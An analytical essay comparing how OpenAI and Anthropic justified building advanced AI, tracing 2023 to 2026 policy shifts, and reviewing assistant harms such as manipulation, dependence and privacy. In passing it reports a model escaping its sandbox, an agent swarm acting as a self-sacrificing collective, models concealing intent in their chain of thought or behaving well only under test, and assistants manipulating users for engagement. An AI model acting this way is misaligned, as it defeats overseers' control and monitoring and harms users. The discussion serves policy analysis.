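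In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, OpenAI cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework as two warning signs. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment.

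Three months after signing the optimistic June plan as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026) called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind* and wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. One reason was that OpenAI can rely less and less on its main way of checking on its models, which is to read their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. OpenAI avoids training on this text so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning.

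Pachocki also gave a different reason for continuing from the one OpenAI gave in 2023, which was the enormous benefits of AGI. He still hoped for those benefits, but thought the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other people's AI. He warned that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

The company's policy requests changed too. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four Californian bills on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills but reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. The change is not a complete reversal, since OpenAI had already said in November 2025 that superintelligence would need a different approach from the models of the time, but that exception became the main subject in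 only ten months.

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal use and public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that models train without internet access during research and that OpenAI can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of this would not have fit the approach in the 2023 essay, in which OpenAI expected to learn mainly from what happened after release.

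Twelve days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. But while OpenAI had considered it undesirable to stop for ever in 2023, its chief executive now thought that stopping short of superintelligence would be right if building it meant giving up human control.

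### Harm that nobody can undo

Trial and error works when the errors are visible and people can recover from them. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, users complain, the company corrects it, and a few people pay a fine. But if a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, the first sign of the problem may be an outbreak. The company would learn from it, but no later correction could undo the harm. The 2023 argument fits cars better, because each crash killed only a few people and everyone else could still demand seatbelts.

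Soares made this objection in 2023. He expected that humanity would at some point have only one chance to get powerful AI right, and did not think that releasing weak systems would prevent this. One difficulty is that a weak system may be a poor guide to how a strong one will behave. Pachocki accepts much of this point. More capable models face situations increasingly unlike their training, and OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how their values will carry over. Even many good conversations with today's assistant are therefore limited evidence of how its successor would behave if it controlled a company's computers.

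There may also be too little time to learn. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that if AI greatly accelerates research, the world will have to handle new problems much faster than its institutions can, without time for "slow trial and error". Iterative deployment assumes a pause between releases long enough for a legislature to notice a problem and act on it. OpenAI's first goal, an automated AI researcher, could shorten that pause.

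The incidents of 2026 pose another problem for the original argument. A model can escape from a test environment before it is released, so a company that relies on release to learn about such dangers will learn too late. Releasing models cautiously doesn't help either if a model can do the damage from inside the laboratory.

OpenAI's best reply is Altman's statement in April that iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy. He also wanted defences that work against any disease, whoever creates it, and wanted to use the models quickly to secure important software against cyberattacks. Withholding a model wouldn't remove the danger if a rival released a similar one a few months later, and people who had already used an earlier model to repair their systems would be better prepared. Lehane, citing Brockman, calls this opportunity the "defenders window".

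That is a good case for giving hospitals and software maintainers early access to new models, but a weaker one for giving everyone access at once, because attackers would get it too. OpenAI has also moved some of the learning earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). It said it was still working towards complete safety cases, in which a developer argues from evidence that the risk is acceptable. These checks before release are much more relevant to irreversible harm than release itself, and the 2023 essay offered little on them beyond suggestions for the future.

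### Whose power does access increase?

A personal AGI would give its owner more power in some ways. Someone who can't afford a lawyer could understand a contract, and a small firm could do work that once required a large staff. But the supplier would still choose what the assistant refuses to do, how much it costs and when to replace it. If everyone on Earth had a personal AGI from OpenAI, billions of people would be more capable but also dependent on one company.

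Altman's own account of the economics of AI suggests another problem. In *Three Observations* he wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal gain in intelligence takes several times the resources of the last. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that as intelligence rises in equal steps, its value grows faster than exponentially.

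Suppose that each step up in capability costs ten times as much as the one before, that the best model costs $1,000 a day to use, and that most people can afford only $100, which buys a model one step down. A year later, $100 buys the former $1,000 model, but anyone still spending $1,000 has also moved up a step. The gap is still one step, and if Altman is right about value, that step is now worth more. Everyone is better off, but those with the most money, including the developer, have gained the most. Altman saw that equality would not come automatically and suggested giving everyone a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power, though he thought that driving down prices might be enough.

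In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI expected advanced AI to become a "foundational utility", like electricity or clean water. This comparison doesn't settle the matter in OpenAI's favour, because buying electricity doesn't give households control over the power company. In the United States, public commissions regulate what power companies charge. OpenAI's policy agenda calls for these commissions to make data centres pay for the extra costs they create, but OpenAI has not asked for a commission to set the price of ChatGPT.

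Altman does seem to take the danger seriously. In August 2026 he publicly worried that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). His best answer is in *Our principles*, which says that access is not enough and that democratic processes, not AI labs alone, must settle the key decisions. He could add that the obvious alternative to wide access is worse, since a company or government that kept the best AI to itself would have even more power over everyone else. Competition also helps, because customers who dislike one assistant can switch to another.

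This answer is a convincing defence of selling AI widely instead of hoarding it. But it relies on public institutions to restrain the supplier, and Lehane acknowledged in September 2026 that frontier laboratories still largely set their own rules for managing the most serious risks. The November proposal for limits on superintelligence would require developers to show that their safeguards work before passing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it. An agreement would also have to name who reviews that evidence and who can order a developer to pause.

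## Anthropic: a dangerous technology should be built by those who take the danger seriously

OpenAI has mostly justified building AGI by its benefits, but Anthropic's founders start from the dangers, so they have to explain why people who think a technology could be catastrophic should help build it. They answer that other companies will build it anyway, and that the outcome will be better if a cautious company is among the leaders. Almost everything Anthropic and Dario Amodei have published on the subject since 2023 depends on this answer, including the 2026 essays in favor of the industry slowing down.

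### The argument of 2023

*Core views on AI safety* begins with a forecast. The computing power behind the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and in 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as it gets larger and trains on more data. Anthropic estimated that training GPT-3 took about 250 times as much computing power as training GPT-2, that the best models of 2023 took perhaps another 50 times as much, and that the next five years might bring a further thousandfold increase. The company drew on trends like these to put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. It admitted that the whole picture might be "completely wrongheaded" and that working in the field might have biased its judgement.

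Anthropic also believed that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well. People supervising a system more capable than themselves would be like a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Rapid progress could also set off races in which companies or governments deployed systems they had no good reason to trust.

None of this yet explains why a worried company should train large models itself. Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers need the strongest ones:

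- The worst problems may appear only in models near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself using a written set of principles.
- Researchers need to see how the results of a method change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, probably only experiments on large models can prove it.

These are good reasons for careful researchers to have access to the strongest models, but another company could build those models. Anthropic addresses this in a footnote, saying that ordinary access to another company's model is not enough because the research involves retraining models and examining how they work inside. Another developer could in principle let outsiders do this, much as Amodei now wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company. But in 2023 Anthropic would have depended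 on its competitors' goodwill for that access.

Anthropic recognized that safety-minded researchers might hasten the arrival of a dangerous technology by building it, but that if they were too cautious, they would end up studying systems far behind the frontier. At first the company leaned towards caution. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also kept most of its research on general capabilities unpublished to avoid speeding up the field.

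### Three scenarios

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It described three possibilities and a role for itself in each.

| Scenario | How hard safety turns out to be | What Anthropic should do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely enough. The main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in international power | Help people get the benefits sooner, reduce present harms, and perhaps advise policymakers |
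| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, then find safe training methods and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety methods fail, and sound the alarm so that the world can prevent development |

In a "near-pessimistic" case, the company thought the world might need to halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

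This plan is attractive because the same research helps in all three scenarios. Better methods for making systems safe might prevent a catastrophe, and better methods for measuring safety would show whether those methods had worked. If every attempt failed, the failures would be evidence for stopping.

The scenarios are hard to tell apart. A model that passes very hard tests might be safe, or it might be capable enough to behave well whenever it detects signs of a test, so good results fit both the best scenario and the worst. Anthropic hoped that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, would eventually distinguish the scenarios. The company wrote that until then, it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

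Read strictly, that rule would have required the company to stop, because in the pessimistic scenario nobody should develop very advanced AI. Anthropic evidently meant something weaker, such as staying alert and continuing to test. It planned to let an outside organisation evaluate its models, but it did not say what finding would settle which scenario was true. If the evidence pointed to the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would have to announce that nobody should build more advanced versions of its main product.

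### Benefits, if everything goes right

Amodei began *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he and Anthropic usually talk about risks instead of benefits:

- It does more good. Market forces will probably deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people can still change the size of the risks.
- A company that praises its own technology can sound like a propagandist.
- AI leaders who describe the future they will bring about can sound like prophets leading their people to salvation.
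- Predictions of a radically different future often come with science-fiction trappings that make people take them less seriously.

Even so, he thought people needed something to hope for. He chose five areas where powerful AI could directly improve lives: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning.

Amodei uses an idea from economics to estimate how fast progress could go. Extra intelligence helps only where intelligence is what's missing, just as hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes. He thinks intelligence is often what's missing in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25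 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Amodei infers that having many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. But cells take time to grow and trials on people take years, so he doesn't expect AI to transform medicine immediately.

The essay describes a world in which everything goes right, so Amodei assumes that powerful AI will try to respect the law and avoid harming people, and he leaves misaligned AI for discussions of risk. He therefore estimates how valuable success would be, but not how likely it is. Someone could accept all of the essay's predictions about medicine and still think that developers should wait.

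The first of his four reasons also weakens one argument for Anthropic, because if market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, the company can't claim much credit for them. It then has to justify its existence by making AI safer than it would otherwise have been.

### Danger without "doomerism"

*The Adolescence of Technology* is the counterpart to the essay on benefits. Amodei divides the risks into five categories, based on the worries of an imaginary national security adviser. They range from the AI systems' own aims to the indirect effects of rapid change. He thinks the odds of overcoming these risks are good if people act decisively and carefully.

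He also attacks "doomerism", by which he means the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this caused a backlash that left policymakers thinking mainly about AI's opportunities just as the danger was getting closer.

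Amodei objects to the pessimists' tone, but he also disagrees with them about the technology. Many of them argue that training an AI system to pursue all sorts of goals will teach it to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. Amodei thinks they mistake a neat theory for proof, and that real models are much messier and harder to predict. He still sees that unpredictability as a reason to worry, because a very capable model could develop some strange behaviour that is both persistent and destructive, even if nobody can say in advance how.

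This middle position suits Anthropic's strategy, because a careful builder is useful only if the technology is dangerous and disaster can still be avoided. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei has to believe that good practice and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify what the company is doing. This is a reason to want evidence from people whose jobs don't depend on that belief, though it doesn't make the belief false.

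In January 2026 Amodei still wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", because laws impose costs on people who doubt the risks and might be right, and because rules for a fast-changing technology often backfire. Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California and New York that make frontier developers disclose more about their safety practices. Amodei thought governments should start with such laws and add stronger rules if stronger evidence of the risks appeared.

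He was much firmer about stopping, and called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" untenable. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company declined to follow it, others would get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. The most he could imagine was a "slight moderation", in which democracies would deny their rivals advanced chips, gain a few years' lead, and use some of it to build more carefully.

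### From transparency to a speed limit

By June, Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted the United States to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Models above a certain amount of computing power would have to undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block its release or withdraw it.

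His main evidence for the change was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage frontier AI could do to computer security. He defended having waited, writing that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could easily have missed the most important ones. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort could go to things that hardly mattered, while the list left out some of the biggest risks.

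Amodei wanted lighter regulation of what AI produces. Drug regulators typically take seven or eight years to process a new treatment, and he feared that they would delay many good ones. This fits his view that AI itself needs more restraint than the medicines it might help discover.

Anthropic was also beginning to discuss a pause. That spring or early summer, the company's Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement that raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified halt to development. Such an agreement might break competition law, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). An analysis from Fudan University stresses that the proposal was conditional. Leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop together and prove that they had, which in practice would require both the United States and China. The AI Daily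 Brief reports that Amodei later joined more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories in signing a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

Two developments convinced Amodei to call for a slowdown in September, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The beginnings of recursive self-improvement had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer. The swarm of OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face incident had also behaved like a fanatical collective, with some agents sacrificing themselves for the group. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He noted that milder incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

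His plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would, like Anthropic, admit outside evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take the first step alone, but the other two need the cooperation of competitors or governments.

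Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying those weaker models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

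This is a reasonable reply to people who wanted a pause three years earlier, but it undermines part of Anthropic's own argument from that year. The company had said it needed to train ever stronger models because it could not learn enough about safety from weaker ones. If researchers can now learn an almost endless amount from the models they have, that reason for training the next one is much weaker, and the main reason left is the fear of falling behind.

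In November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. The models must undergo testing and auditing.
3. Outside evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Companies must pace the frontier of AI development as a whole.

The speed limit would be a waiting period before a developer could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, who cites Reuters. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which Amodei said could get longer, and has delayed its next model (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). Amodei also opposes using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones in most areas, and does not want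 compliance with the federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in the essay, strongly agrees with him on both points.

In January, Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable, but in September, less than eight months later, he called for a slower pace. The change is partly one of degree, since he had allowed for "slight moderation" in January and insisted in September that pacing does not mean halting training. But in January he mainly wanted the law to make companies disclose what they were doing, and he now wants it to restrict how they develop models.

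Amodei continues to reject a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build it safely. That promise still allows for the pessimistic scenario of 2023, but he does not say there what evidence would lead Anthropic to stop.

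### Would others build it anyway?

Anthropic's history gives some support to the claim that others would build powerful AI without it. The company held back the first Claude in 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway.

The claim is less convincing about timing. Anthropic's future founders helped to discover the scaling laws and led the training of GPT-3, which showed the rest of the field that spending more on computing power would produce better models. Someone else would probably have discovered this eventually. But the competitors that Anthropic treats as unavoidable were partly following its founders' work, and a few more years of slower progress might have been valuable to the safety researchers the company wanted to help.

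Every competitor can make the same argument, as Pachocki did at OpenAI when he cited the need for defences against other people's AI. If Anthropic and OpenAI each carry on because the other would, each may be right about the other, but neither has shown that they couldn't stop together.

Amodei answers that China would not stop. In its two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its lead in computing power. Anthropic wants to protect that lead through tighter export controls.

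Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would reverse the order. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, American developers could resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

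This disagreement is more useful than the one between stopping for ever and carrying on, because both sides accept that an authoritarian government might win the race. They differ on how much time safety research needs. A modest lead might be long enough if the research needs only another year or two, as Amodei suggests. If it needs ten, the United States could not realistically keep a long enough lead, and Anthropic's approach would fail however well its staff did their jobs.

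### Joining the race to improve it

Even if Amodei is right that others would build powerful AI anyway, Anthropic could make things worse by speeding them up. The argument therefore depends on whether the company reduces the risk by more than it adds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that without Anthropic the other developers would reach powerful AI in 2030, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. Competition from Anthropic brings the date forward by a year, and the lost time raises the risk to 12%. If the company's research and example then cut that risk by a quarter, it falls to 9%, and the world is slightly safer with Anthropic. If they cut it by only a tenth, the risk is 10.8%, and the world would have been safer without the company.

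Amodei admits that there is "a real tension here", because a leading company has more influence over its competitors but also accelerates the field. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, despite many mistakes.

His case for the good effect is what he calls the "Race to the Top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible and then making competitors want to copy them. He says it does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Recruitment is his main example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and competitors can adopt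 safety methods that Anthropic publishes. He wrote in January that other companies had taken up aspects of Constitutional AI.

This probably happens, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. But the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits from the story. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them, although he thinks the effect is usually good.

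The mechanism should also work better for practices that put a company at little commercial disadvantage. A competitor can publish a longer safety report, or adopt a training method that makes its product more pleasant to use, and lose little. But if it copies Anthropic's caution by slowing down, it may lose customers to a company that doesn't. Amodei seems to accept this. In January he wrote that commercial competition would make it increasingly hard for companies to concentrate on the danger of losing control of AI, and concluded, "I believe the only solution is legislation".

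Mowshowitz's main objection is that by competing to build the most capable AI, Anthropic pushes others to do the same, while the safety standard it encourages them to adopt is one he considers "woefully inadequate". He also cites a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could therefore have stayed a little behind the frontier, giving up some of its influence but putting less pressure on everyone else.

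Anthropic could reply that a company far enough behind would lose the researchers and customers who give it influence. But there are options between leading and disappearing, and Anthropic once chose one when it kept Claude private until it was closer to the public competition. In Karpf's judgement, Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026, and the further ahead it gets, the less it can describe its speed as a response to its competitors.

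The response to the September essay is some evidence for Amodei's side. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the proposal, that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed it more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back. Amodei notes that a later White House accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators for the whole industry. An organisation that only studied AI from outside might have struggled to get such a hearing. But a competitor gives up nothing by endorsing a slowdown until it has to slow down.

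The evaluators show how much a company can achieve by example without a law. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors matter because a government can punish a bank that ignores them. An evaluator at Anthropic can report a broken commitment and embarrass the company, which has some value, but cannot order it to stop a training run. Amodei's November outline would require evaluators by law, so on this point he and Karpf still disagree mainly about what a company should get credit for before such a law exists.

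## Risks to the people who use assistants

The dangers that led Amodei to call for a slower pace would affect everyone, whether or not they use an assistant. But an assistant can also harm the person using it, by misleading them, learning too much about them, or becoming so important to them that they neglect other people. Gabriel and colleagues devote six chapters to harms like these, while the essays from OpenAI and Anthropic cover them in a few sentences.

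| Harm | OpenAI, 2023 | Gabriel and colleagues, 2024 | Amodei, January 2026 | Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Absent | Analysed | Analysed, mainly as propaganda | Absent |
| Emotional dependence | Absent | Analysed | Mentioned | Absent |
| Human-like design | Absent | Analysed | Mentioned, through "AI girlfriends" | Absent |
| Misplaced trust | Absent | Analysed | Mentioned | Mentioned |
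| Privacy | Absent | Analysed | Analysed, as state surveillance | Mentioned |
| Damage to well-being | Absent | Analysed | Answered, very briefly | Absent |

Amodei gets the highest grade for well-being because he names an action Anthropic can take, which is to improve Claude's constitution (the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave). The study contains far more analysis but does not commit Google to any action.

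### How an assistant gains influence

Influence is not bad in itself. A doctor who explains why a patient should stop smoking is trying to influence them, but does it by giving reasons that the patient can weigh. The study worries about influence that works in other ways:

- Manipulation gets around a person's reasoning, for instance by playing on a bias.
- Deception gives them a false belief.
- Coercion leaves them with no acceptable alternative.
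- Exploitation takes unfair advantage of their circumstances.

Exploitation doesn't have to leave anyone worse off. Someone dying of thirst in the desert gains by buying water at an outrageous price, but the seller has still wronged them.

An assistant could manipulate people without anyone at the company intending it. The study describes a hypothetical fitness assistant whose developer trains it to keep users engaged. Training might then favour messages that bring people back, including ones that hide the risks of too much exercise or tell people to keep going so that they will be "date ready". In this example, engagement is high but some users injure themselves.

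Personalisation strengthens this kind of influence. The more people tell an assistant, the better its advice fits them, so they trust it more and tell it more. The same information can reveal their insecurities.

A human-like manner adds to the effect, because people respond socially to machines largely without meaning to. In experiments from the 1990s that the study cites, participants were polite to computers even though they knew they were machines. Reminding people of their loneliness made them see vaguely humanoid robots as more human. An assistant can also have this manner without its developers intending it. One analysis found that about a fifth of the dialogues in common training data contain remarks that would sound human-like coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a film.

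Someone who feels close to an assistant may tell it things they would otherwise tell only a partner. They may also adopt its opinions, or feel guilty for neglecting it. A developer can reduce this closeness by cutting phrases such as "I feel", choosing a plainly artificial voice, or limiting the assistant's memory, though limiting its memory also makes it less useful.

Telling people that they are talking to a machine is easier, and the study found near-consensus that assistants should do it. In one experiment, labelling health messages as AI-generated made people less willing to endorse them. But people form bonds with systems they know are machines, so a label probably reduces misplaced trust more than it reduces attachment.

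Little evidence existed about newer assistants, so these chapters rely heavily on research into robots, older voice assistants and companion apps such as Replika. Most of the experiments on trust took place in controlled settings.

### When a relationship becomes inappropriate

Gabriel and colleagues don't say what a good relationship with an assistant looks like, because people reasonably disagree about that. They only try to identify bad ones, using four values from human relationships:

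- **Benefit.** A relationship that regularly costs someone more than it gives them is suspect. An assistant that insults its user or gives dangerous advice fails this test.
- **Flourishing.** Friends sometimes disagree, which helps people notice their mistakes. An assistant that always agrees removes this friction, and its user may start to expect the same from other people.
- **Autonomy.** If a user would find it very hard to part with an assistant, somebody could exploit the attachment to push them into a decision.
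- **Care.** Suppose a visually impaired person turns down a local support programme because an assistant already helps them get around the city, and then the company withdraws the product. The study argues that a company whose users depend on it for a basic need owes them more than an ordinary seller would.

People also depend on each other, sometimes unequally, but a person can make an exploitative friend feel ashamed or hurt them by losing respect for them. A user can't do this to an assistant, because it has no feelings to appeal to. The study concludes that developers should not deliberately create emotional dependence, for example by having an assistant say that it missed the user. It suggests therapy as a possible model, because therapists are friendly but keep a professional distance.

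It is harder to say when an assistant is good for someone. The chapter on well-being describes three philosophical theories, which can give different answers even in a simple case. Suppose a lonely man spends every evening talking to an assistant and enjoys it. If well-being is pleasure, he is doing well. If it is getting what one wants, the answer may depend on whether he would still want this after thinking it over. If some things, such as deep relationships, are good for people however they feel about them, he is probably missing something. A developer has to choose something to measure, even if it doesn't settle the debate. If it measures time spent talking, it will count his evenings as a success whichever theory is right.

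Better measures of well-being also have problems. Health can be a poor stand-in for well-being, even towards the end of life. In one study, illness explained only 20% of the variation in the well-being people reported. A measure that works at first may also become uninformative as users adapt to an assistant. The study leaves open whether assistants should improve people's well-being or merely avoid damaging it.

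### Trust and privacy

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what an assistant can do and whose interests it serves. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish competence trust, which is trust in an assistant's abilities, from alignment trust, which is trust that it serves the user's interests. Someone who lets a chatbot manage their pension because it writes fluently may have too much competence trust, while someone who refuses help from a medical system that outperforms doctors has too little and misses out on its benefits. Alignment trust is misplaced when a user thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit them, but it favours airlines that have paid for preferential treatment.

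Experience corrects some of this. In the research the study reviews, trust in robots starts low and rises with use, whereas trust in virtual assistants starts high and falls. But users can't easily find out what a developer has trained an assistant to do. The study therefore recommends that developers design assistants that don't seem more capable than they are, and publish claims that outsiders can check. It also recommends that regulators and auditors hold developers to account, because a company's internal processes "may lack real teeth". A company improves its reputation as soon as it makes a voluntary commitment, and faces few consequences if it later breaks it.

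The chapter on privacy adopts the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy as "contextual integrity", which means that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. It rejects a simple division of information into private and public. For example, a patient's medical history can be shared with a team of doctors the patient has never met, but not with the patient's colleagues.

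An assistant has to move between settings where it should share different information. When it arranges dinner with another person's assistant, it should not reveal that the restaurant has to be near the sexual health clinic where the user's partner has an appointment. But an assistant can also fail by sharing too little. If the user collapses, it should give the emergency services the user's location and relevant medical history.

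Models can also memorise personal details from their training data and repeat them. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise during training. In the standard definition, including or leaving out one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the probability changes by at most about a tenth, so an attacker can learn very little about whether the person was in the data. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise, so the model learns less.

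This does not protect the stored conversations. The study points out that a court may order a company to hand over what it keeps on its servers. In May 2025 a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete.

### Emotional dependence in the essays

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman expected gradual release to let people "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of AI. This is about as close as OpenAI's 2023 essay comes to discussing harm to individual users. Its list of questions for society, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training*, doesn't mention dependence on AI. Anthropic's *Core views* set aside the dangers of then-current systems as a whole. *Machines of Loving Grace* looks forward to an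 AI coach that studies how people behave and helps them do better, but the essay is about benefits, so it doesn't discuss dependence on the coach.

Dependence first appears in the January 2026 essay. Amodei twice mentions "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that develop or get worse while someone talks to a chatbot. In the section on seizing power, he takes it as a sign that stronger models could brainwash people on behalf of a dictator or an AI company, and admits that the second possibility is awkward for him to raise. In the section on indirect effects, he mentions it alongside suicide and romantic relationships with AI. He also asks whether most people could become addicted to AI, or end up "puppeted" by a system that tells them what to do and say at all times. He thinks this could happen through "normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions".

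That describes the cause well, but it is odd to file it under indirect effects, since an assistant directly affects the person talking to it. Amodei also says he could come up with dozens of these scenarios with the creator of the television series *Black Mirror*. Gabriel and colleagues had already published quite a few, with references. Amodei proposes that models should have their users' long-term interests at heart, in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. The study's chapter on well-being explains why this is so difficult: an assistant that overrides people's wishes for their own good can easily become paternalistic.

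In their plan for a personal AGI, Altman and Pachocki touch on over-reliance when they write that AI should not replace human judgement about what matters. They mention privacy once, in a list, and don't mention attachment or distress. Yet an assistant that helps someone with medical bills, a business and an ageing parent would have detailed information about that person and would be hard to give up.

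The plan is short, but this omission is still hard to excuse because OpenAI had its own figures on the problem by June 2026. Amodei's two later essays are about the pace of development, and dependence is not part of their argument.

### What the companies measured

OpenAI did not study its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until it began working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the autumn of 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

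The main result of the collaboration was a trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or to one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. According to OpenAI, the team registered its plan in advance and measured four things:

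- loneliness
- time spent with real people
- emotional dependence on the chatbot
- problematic use

People who used ChatGPT more each day did worse on all four measures, whatever the mode or type of conversation, according to the abstract quoted by Fortune (2025).

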